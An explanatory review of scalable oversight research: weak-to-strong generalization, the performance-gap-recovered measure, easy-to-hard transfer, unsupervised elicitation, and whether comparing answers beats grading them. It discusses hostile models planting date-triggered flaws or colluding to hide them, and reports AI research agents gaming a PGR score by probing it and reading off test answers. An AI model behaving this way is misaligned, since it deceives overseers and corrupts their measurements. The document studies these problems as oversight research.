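An overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important studies, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help. Engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but somebody has to think of a dependency before it can go into the diagram. Working out what the ten studies have in common would also be hard for a person who had carried them all out alone, so checking does look about as hard as doing in this case.

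Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is worth pursuing, but they consider it an open question how often the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. Where the pieces are easier to judge, overseers could use the combined verdicts to train a model on the hard task, or to test whether a model trained on easier tasks also does the hard one well. They want researchers to develop decomposition methods that account for correlated errors, and to test them on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring it by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have fewer pieces to check and combine.

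### Honest mistakes and hostile ones

Some of these objections require a model that works against its overseer. The halting example matters little if the model is honest, because it can write a simpler program or explain its reasoning when asked. The problem becomes serious if the model tries to make the checker fail, or if training favours outputs that the checker misjudges. A model trained on approval may become what Wentworth calls an "implicit" adversary, learning to produce work whose flaws people overlook without ever intending to deceive anyone.

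Wentworth's argument about bought goods doesn't assume that manufacturers are hostile, since none of them wants its customers to have sore necks. An honest model can likewise leave out something important that both it and the overseer missed. Among the properties Wentworth considers hard to verify, strategic deception is hostile by definition, but a model could be wrong about what counts as a human without being hostile.

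Honest mistakes and deliberately planted flaws can both go undiscovered, but tests reveal much more about honest mistakes. Suppose the bank's engineer replays a million randomly chosen payments and none goes wrong. If future payments resemble past ones, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million will fail. But a hostile model could write software that works correctly until a particular date, and the engineer would learn nothing about that flaw from the replay.

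Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and limit their argument to honest models. Copies of an honest model may all miss the same flaw because they learned from the same data. Hostility would make these correlated errors worse, because copies of a hostile model could all deliberately leave the flaw unreported.

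## The case that a strong model can learn past its supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues suggest that an overseer's verdicts may not always have to be right, though arguments about whether checking is easy usually assume that they do. If a model can write complicated code, they argue, it should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. The labels, meaning the verdicts the model learns from, then only have to show it which of the things it already knows the overseer is asking about, without teaching it anything new. Labels that are right most of the time may be enough.

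The model could also learn to reproduce its overseer's mistakes, because training rewards it for predicting the labels even when they are wrong. A very capable model might become good at predicting what its overseer would say, and the bank would then have a model that repeats the engineer's own opinion of the software.

### A weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling

Burns and colleagues tested which of these happens by using a small model as the overseer. They fine-tuned it on correct labels (fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on one task) and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels without correcting any of them. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels. This copy is the strong ceiling, and its accuracy shows what the larger model can do with perfect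 supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 81% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21/30 = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. A PGR that sounds high can still leave a lot of errors, as in this example, where the student gets 19% of the questions wrong and the ceiling gets 10% wrong.

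### Half the gap on language tasks, a tenth on comparisons

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The student did better than its supervisor in almost every combination, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

The *language tasks* were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a review is positive. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors. Larger students recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half. This trend is encouraging because the method is meant for models far stronger than their overseers.

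In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap.

Results were worst in *reward modelling*, where the models had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The labels in this task are comparisons, like those used in RLHF, so having a weak supervisor compare answers instead of grading them doesn't by itself make its mistakes harmless. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They list as an open question why reward modelling differs from the language tasks.

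They also tried three ways of improving the results. The first was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The second was to work up to the student in small steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, but barely helped on the language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. The third was to first train the student on the text of the conversations, without showing which answers people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points in reward modelling.

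None of the three methods worked in every setting. Other researchers have since had strong models learn from pairs of weak models' outputs, trained them on weak models' critiques, or used debate to improve the weak labels.

### Mistakes that are too hard to imitate

Suppose the bank's engineer labels 1,000 changes to the software as safe or faulty and gets 300 wrong, with no pattern to the mistakes. A student could reproduce all 1,000 labels only by memorising the mistakes. Labelling every change correctly would match 700 of the engineer's labels, and no other simple rule would match more. A student that already knows what a faulty change looks like will probably settle on that rule, and would then be right about the 300 changes the engineer got wrong.

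Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to imitate the labels they were trained on. In a smaller experiment with artificial labels, students also generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

But the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Finding that peak requires correct labels, which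 an overseer wouldn't have.

Theorists have tried to state the condition for success exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an inequality introduced by Charikar and colleagues in 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the trained student's predictions are from its training labels, and ε is a residual term. If ε is small, the student improves on its supervisor by at least roughly the misfit.

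This is easiest to see with squared errors and a student that can represent only some of the possible patterns. If the truth is one of those patterns, and training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels, then the supervisor's error splits into a part the student can represent and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squares of the two parts add up to the supervisor's squared error. If that total is 5, of which the student can represent 1, the student ends up with a squared error of 1. The remaining 4 is the misfit between the student and the labels, and it equals the student's improvement over the supervisor.

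The argument works because the student can represent the truth better than it can represent the mistakes. Disagreeing with the labels doesn't help in itself, since a student that answered at random would also disagree with them often. According to the 2025 paper, such analyses often assume that the student can represent the truth, and they don't explain why the effect usually appears only with a larger student. If anything, one would expect a larger student to be able to represent more of the mistakes too.

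Other theories rely on the student having greater capacity than its teacher, on regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or on stopping training early. Regularization and early stopping could both keep a student from fitting its teacher's mistakes even if it has the capacity to fit them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several of these theories.

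### Mistakes the student can learn

Now suppose the engineer's 300 mistakes have a pattern, because the engineer doesn't understand the bank's rounding rules and approves every change that breaks them. The rule "faulty, unless the fault is in the rounding" then fits the labels better than the correct rule does. A strong student can easily recognise rounding code, so it can learn the exception, and more labels from the same engineer will reinforce it. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that just fits the labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

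Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that whether a student does better than its supervisor can depend on the kind of error the supervisor makes. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Numbers like these arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1. If the student filters out the large part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the small part instead, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

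So a bank choosing among several engineers to provide the labels shouldn't necessarily choose the most accurate one. An engineer who makes many scattered mistakes might be a better teacher than one who makes fewer but more consistent ones. Li and Cai prove that the bank can't, in general, tell which engineer is the better teacher by training a student on each one's labels and comparing the students' predictions. In their example, two situations look identical to anyone without correct labels, down to the predictions of any student trained in them. Yet learning from one of the supervisors lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. In the worst case, no procedure that uses only unlabelled data can do better than a coin flip at telling whether the student will improve.

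A few correct labels may be enough to choose among supervisors. The number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, and that count is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however complicated the student is. But these theorems cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a simple final layer on top of an otherwise fixed network, so they don't apply to fine-tuning a whole language model.

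Mistakes can also follow a pattern that is already in the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where a label correlates with something irrelevant, such as a demographic group or the data collection method. It proposes training the student again on only the examples it is most confident about. This seems less promising for the engineer's rounding mistakes, because a student that has learned a consistent mistake may be confident about it.

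### What the student knew beforehand

If weak labels only bring out what the strong model already knows, they shouldn't help a model that hasn't learned much yet. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 copies of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Models with about 1 billion parameters provided the labels, and the tasks were again reward modelling for helpfulness and harmlessness.

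The earliest copies, including about the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later copies improved steadily until their results levelled off and began to fluctuate. Yao and colleagues also tested how well a simple linear classifier, trained on correct labels, could predict the right answer from each copy's internal activity. In one setting, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the weakly supervised student did. This is partly expected because the student was itself a linear layer on top of a fixed model, so a copy that is easy to classify from with correct labels should also be easier to classify from with slightly wrong ones. Still, the dependence on pretraining is what one would expect if a model must already have the relevant knowledge before weak supervision begins.

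A model that knows the task well should also need very few labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On a set of school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. On a set of preferences between answers, it worked much better than training on labels from paid human raters.

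This supports the idea that the knowledge is already in the model, but the model also contains a lot of other knowledge, and the method could pick that out instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When they added a character who agreed with one of the two at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead changed the tense of one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by less than 2 points, presumably because tense stands out less to the model. In another test, the methods were meant to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct, but nearly all of them sorted by political leaning instead.

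Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, though they point out that it rewards confidence in similar ways. Weak labels could help, because even an unreliable overseer can show that the question is about correctness and not politics. But they help only if the overseer's mistakes aren't correlated with the irrelevant feature. For example, an engineer who tends to agree with whoever wrote the code would point the model towards the author's opinion instead of correctness.

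### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

The overseer could remove bad labels before training instead of relying on the student to ignore them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then fine-tune the student on only the labels this network rates most likely to be correct.

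The results were best in chess. A teacher with 0.6 billion parameters solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of its labels that passed the filter were correct. A student with 14 billion parameters trained on those labels solved 44.1% of the puzzles, compared with 38.1% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of correct labels. When each student became the teacher of the next larger one, the final score rose to 48.2%.

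Weak labels can beat correct ones partly because the filter also determines which puzzles the student sees, and it tends to select easier ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student did about as well (43.6%), so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. Some of the moves counted as wrong were also good, and the chess program Stockfish often rated them above the official solution.

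The method did less well in other cases. In chess, a student with 13 billion parameters reached 41.5% with a teacher from another family of models, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct labels. On competition mathematics, filtering raised one student's score only from 26.0% to 26.6%, but there was little room for improvement, since training on correct labels gave 27.4%.

Training the filter also requires correct labels. In chess, these came from the same collection of puzzles. For mathematics and general knowledge, they came from other datasets in the same format, and the filter worked less well when the kind of task changed. The bank would need a lot of software that somebody had already judged correctly, and it would have to hope that the new software was similar enough for the filter to work.

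An overseer with no correct labels could look for agreement between several weak supervisors instead. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, do this for the individual steps of arguments in biology. They rate a step's label as more reliable if different supervisors agree on it and on similar steps. However, their supervisors know the correct final answer when they label the steps, and somebody overseeing a stronger model usually wouldn't know it.

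### AI agents that look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much better result on comparisons, found by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the labels marked which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97 after five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

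One of their methods, which reached 0.93, comes close to using weak labels only as a pointer. It searches the strong model's internal activity for a direction that gives confident answers and reverses them when the two responses swap places. Such a direction separates the responses but doesn't show which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the weak label and the strong model's own signal agree. The direction could still track some other difference, such as length, which would also reverse when the responses swap places.

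The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they could try many random starting points and keep whichever happened to score best. Some also found the correct answer to a test question by changing their answer to it and checking whether the score went up. On the coding task, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries of this kind.

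A fairer test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still about twice the human baseline. Another successful method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's normal training system. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only the simplest way of asking for them.

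The agents' success shows that poor results on comparisons aren't inevitable, at least for small models. But the agents needed correct labels, which they saw only as a score, to know which of their many attempts had worked. Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many fields could eventually help train models to judge fuzzy research. No such score exists there, so people would have to trust the method without being able to measure its PGR.

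### Training on easy problems

An overseer who can judge easy cases correctly doesn't have to label the hard ones. The engineer could label only small changes, where mistakes are rare, and rely on the model to apply the same standard to the 200,000 lines. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. The labels are more accurate than labels on the hard cases would be, but they come from easier problems than the ones the model is needed for.

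Early results were encouraging. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found the same year that reward models trained on easy problems can judge harder ones, even though models trained to solve easy problems don't necessarily solve harder ones. That would be good news for oversight, which depends on judging.

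Kordi and colleagues themselves found much weaker transfer. They used the results of thousands of models on six well-known tests to estimate each question's difficulty. Their formula, which comes from educational testing, gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. They then sorted each test into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly on nearby levels. On a test of university-level knowledge, a model trained on the easiest level improved on other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle levels upwards. When the difference in difficulty was large enough, models sometimes did worse than before training.

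There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Some of the levels had only about 75 to 120 questions, which is little to train on. On one of the tests, training on any level hardly changed the scores on the others, so there may have been little to gain from training. An overseer also needs transfer from questions that people can label to questions that they can't, which is different from transfer between questions that are easy and hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found that most measures of difficulty for people were only weakly related to difficulty for models. They see this as a flaw in the earlier studies, whose "hard" questions may have been easy for the models. But it also means that some questions people can't judge may be easy for a model, and labels on easy problems might then be enough.

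The transfer worked surprisingly well in one example from Canavan and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activity, using only simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands. The classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50%. The larger model presumably represented truth in a more general way, which the classifier could learn from the easy examples. The method was less reliable on the mathematics problems with the agreeing character and on the political statements, where something else was more prominent than truth.

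### Answers that are already in the training data

The main objection to all these experiments is that they use questions with known answers, which may have appeared in the strong model's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training data contained simple science questions like those in one of their language tasks. A weak label may then only elicit an answer that was already in that data. Knowledge that people don't have would not be written out there, and might be harder to elicit.

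*Trust Functions* shows how well a strong model can do before it is trained on a task. On general knowledge, the weak teacher scored 52.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.0% after training on correct labels. But the student scored 79.4% before any training on the task. By the PGR formula, it had recovered 78% of the gap without a single weak label. A high PGR on its own therefore doesn't show whether the weak supervision did anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score.

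Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label images for a stronger model that had learned only from unlabeled pictures. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend on having read the answers. But people are good at sorting pictures into categories, so the result is limited evidence about knowledge that no person has.

Known answers also let people notice when a method fails. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody can label the real task, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. The bank's engineer faces this risk because he or she can't judge a change to the payment software. If the model disagrees with the engineer about the change, it may have learned past the engineer's mistake, or it may have learned the wrong idea of what counts as faulty. The engineer can't tell which, and a good PGR on other tasks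 is at best indirect evidence.

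## Is comparing two answers easier than grading one?

An engineer who can't say whether a change to payment software is safe may still be able to say which of two versions is better. Comparing answers helps a weak overseer only if it ranks two answers correctly more often than grading them separately would.

### What a judge gains from a second answer

A grade reflects the judge's leniency as well as the answer's quality. One engineer may give a sound piece of code 8 out of 10 and another may give it 6. If different engineers grade two versions of the code, or one engineer grades them on different days, the difference in leniency can hide the difference in quality. A judge who sees both versions together applies the same leniency to both, so it cancels out.

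Suppose version A is better than version B by 1 point, and a judge grades each one separately. Each grade is the true quality plus the judge's leniency, which varies from grade to grade with a standard deviation of 2, plus other noise with a standard deviation of 1. If these are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two grades has a variance of 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. Version A then gets the higher grade with probability Φ(1/3.2) = 62%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In a joint comparison, the judge applies the same leniency to both versions, so it cancels. The variance falls to 2 × 1² = 2, and the judge picks A with probability Φ(1/1.41) = 76%.

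Comparing two versions side by side cancels only the errors that affect both equally. If B has a tidier style that judges overvalue by 1.5 points, B looks better by half a point, and the joint comparison is right only 36% of the time. Separate grades with the same bias would be right 44% of the time, because their extra noise sometimes offsets the bias. Adding judges who share the bias would make the result less accurate. A majority of nine such judges, comparing independently, would be right only 19% of the time, compared with 96% without the bias.

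A second answer can also help the judge find errors. If two answers to the same question disagree, at least one is wrong, and the error is probably near the point where they first differ. The engineer could run last year's payments through both versions of the software and read only the code that handles the payments for which the results differ.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested whether adding comparisons to grades helps a model pick correct solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem, then graded each one repeatedly by looking for errors. When the three highest-graded solutions had nearly the same grade but different final answers, it compared them in pairs, finding where they diverged and deciding which was right at each point. On 500 competition problems, choosing by grade alone gave a correct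 solution to 457, slightly fewer than taking the most common answer (460). Adding the comparisons raised this to 467. On another 200 mathematics problems, the comparisons raised the number from 125 to 135, and the gains on two other sets were smaller.

The comparisons helped most where the grades were too generous. On the 500 problems, the top three solutions had an average grade of nearly 90%, so the grades hardly separated them. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook an error but can recognise it when told where it is. Some of the gain may also come from the extra computation, since the model repeated every comparison 100 times.

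### Turning comparisons into scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a number on either. In his model, every item has a quality *q*, and a judge compares two qualities with some random error. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, with a slightly different curve:

Thurstone: P(A beats B) = Φ((q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>) / σ)

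Bradley–Terry: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>)/σ</sup>)

Here σ measures how noisy the comparisons are. The joint comparison of the two software versions follows Thurstone's model with σ = √2. With σ = 1 and a quality difference of 1, the better item wins 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Given enough comparisons, a computer can find the qualities that make the observed verdicts most likely. RLHF usually trains the reward model this way, adjusting its scores until the outputs people preferred tend to score higher.

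These formulas depend only on the difference between the two qualities. The better item wins 73% of the time whether the qualities are 1 and 0 or −99 and −100. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets the zero point arbitrarily, by requiring all the qualities to add up to zero. So comparisons can rank a thousand versions of the payment software without showing whether even the best is fit to use.

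Both models also assume that all the items lie on one scale. No set of scores on one scale can describe a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found such cycles in model judges. With such a judge, a researcher who ranks many answers by comparing each with one fixed answer can get a different ranking by choosing a different fixed answer.

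### People who compare and people who score

A comparison has only two possible results, while a score out of 100 has many more, and two scores also show which is higher. If people compared two things by first scoring each in their heads, asking for the scores instead would lose nothing.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each experiment, 100 participants either gave every item a number or said which item in each pair had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into the same kind of comparisons and counted the errors. Nobody knows the right answer for advertising taglines or search results, so for those two tasks the error is how often participants disagreed with each other.

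| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
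| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on all seven tasks, though the difference was small for taglines. For distances between cities, the scores put pairs in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Comparing was also faster, partly because each pair needed one judgment instead of two scores.

These results can't be explained by some participants being consistently more lenient than others, because the same person scored both items in a pair. Either people's strictness changed from one item to the next, or, as Shah and colleagues suggest, people don't compare things by scoring each one first.

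They also worked out when comparisons are better than scores, even though each comparison carries less information. The best achievable squared error per item, when estimating the qualities of *d* items from *n* scores, is dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in a single score. With *n* comparisons, the error is also proportional to d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how noisy the comparisons are and how far apart the items are in quality. Collecting more judgments therefore doesn't change which method is better. They advise trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known, and using comparisons if they turn out to be accurate enough. Someone overseeing a stronger model may not have any such items that are as difficult as the ones they need to judge.

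The tasks above needed little expertise, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either compared these in pairs or scored each against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Rankings based on the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while those based on rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

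The two methods differed much less on individual judgments. A single comparison favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Each ranking combined about 17 judgments for each pair of levels, which magnifies a small advantage. If 17 independent judges are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time.

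The intended order is also a questionable standard. Yang and colleagues created the quality levels by prompting the model for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on qualities such as depth and precision. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the variation realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100, so some answers meant to be worse may have been just as good. The lawyers who graded also had to follow a rubric, and they might have scored better by giving an overall mark. The study is therefore stronger evidence that comparing works better than scoring with these rubrics than that it works better than grading in general.

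### What happens with model judges

Results for model judges are mixed. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the results most favourable to pairs. Eight models scored answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. They saw the two answers to a prompt either separately or together, and *MENLO* inferred their preferences from the scores. When the judges saw both answers together, they matched people's verdicts (win, loss or tie) 10 to 18 percentage points more often. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. The judges were still grading each answer, so seeing a second answer can improve grading as well as comparison. Showing them three graded examples helped much less. However, the people who provided the reference scores had also seen both answers together, which may have favoured judges who did the same.

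Model judges often give two answers the same grade, but asking them to compare the answers directly can still identify the better one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, the two scores were equal although one answer was better by the reference standard. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%.

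Researchers can also recover some of this information without comparisons. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models rate political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was. The scores clustered on a few numbers, and one model gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparing pairs of texts worked better than using these plain scores. But a model also assigns a probability to every possible score, so the researchers could average the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model puts 60% on a score of 6 and 40% on 7, the text gets 6.4. After seeing five examples, models scoring this way ranked the texts at least as well as they did by comparing pairs. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged how much members of Congress were grandstanding, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ranking,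 against 0.56 for its comparisons.

The human ranking in this study came from comparisons, so the reference standard didn't favour single scores. But the texts weren't answers to a common question, and a judge couldn't use the differences between them to find an error. The averaging method also doesn't work for a human overseer, who can't report a probability for every score.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) found no consistent difference between scoring and comparing. The researchers checked 12 open models' judgments of replies to hateful messages against experts' judgments. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not be used to rank the replies. Some models that did vary their scores agreed with the experts more when scoring than when comparing. The reference answers may have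 favoured scoring, because the researchers derived the correct order of each pair from experts' scores for single replies, and about half the pairs were ties.

For code, which is closer to the bank's problem, the evidence favours comparison. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict which of two programs people would prefer. Scoring each program separately on a list of criteria was less accurate than asking a model for one overall comparison, which was right 60.4% of the time. Comparing the programs on each criterion was more accurate than scoring them separately. Combined with several other changes, including guidance drawn from earlier human verdicts, it reached 66.3%. But these figures measure agreement with people's preferences, and people can prefer a program that has a serious fault.

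Comparisons may also help train a judge that will later grade single answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that training small judges on both pairs and single answers improved their verdicts on single answers by 2.5 points.

Much of the advantage of comparing answers seems to come from how poorly models use a grading scale. The advantage shrinks or disappears when researchers get finer-grained scores from the same model.

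### Whether weaker judges gain less

Most of these studies report only whether comparing helps on average, but someone overseeing a stronger model needs to know what it does for a weak judge. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges read 2,046 descriptions of what happened in a computer game about landing a spacecraft, and either scored them from 0 to 10 or compared them. The game's reward determined the correct order, and a tie counted as half right.

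Flash-Lite ordered 57.1% of the pairs correctly by scoring and 65.2% by comparing, while Flash ordered 55.3% and 66.0% correctly. Comparing helped both judges, and it helped Flash, the stronger one, more (9.9 points against 8.2). However, the uncertainty ranges of these two gains overlap widely. Most of the difference comes from Flash being worse at scoring, since it was hardly better than Flash-Lite at comparing. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of its pairs were ties. When Yu had the judges rank whole groups of descriptions, the pattern was the same but somewhat clearer, with gains of 10.5 points for Flash and 7.2 for Flash-Lite.

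Zhao and colleagues provide a harder test with more judges. They collected difficult problems left over from their search experiments, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Judges either said whether a single solution was correct, or saw both, knew that at least one was correct, and said which. If a judge accepts a share *p* of the correct solutions and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones, its separate verdicts order a pair correctly (p + r)/2 of the time, counting ties as half right. This makes it possible to set the two tasks side by side:

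| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | Right order from separate verdicts | Right order from comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

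Comparing two solutions clearly helped only one of the five judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. The ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash gained nothing, and comparing made GPT-4o worse than a coin flip. This suggests that a disagreement between two solutions is useful only to a judge that can work out which one is right. For example, an engineer who finds that two versions of a program round a payment differently still needs to know the correct rounding rule. These models are old now, but a weak overseer would face the same problem.

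Two other studies also suggest that comparing requires some ability. In the study of political texts, Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ranking of grandstanding, but its comparisons had a correlation of only 0.36. The difference was smaller for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (0.65 for scoring and 0.54 for comparing). In the counterspeech study, larger models agreed with experts significantly more than smaller ones from the same family did when they compared replies, but not when they scored them.

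The lawyers showed, if anything, the opposite pattern, since comparing had the smallest advantage over rubric scores for the most senior ones. Less experienced lawyers may have found it harder to apply a scale but still recognised which work was better. Even they were qualified to do the task themselves, though, and none of these experiments had people compare work well beyond their own ability.

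### Order and length

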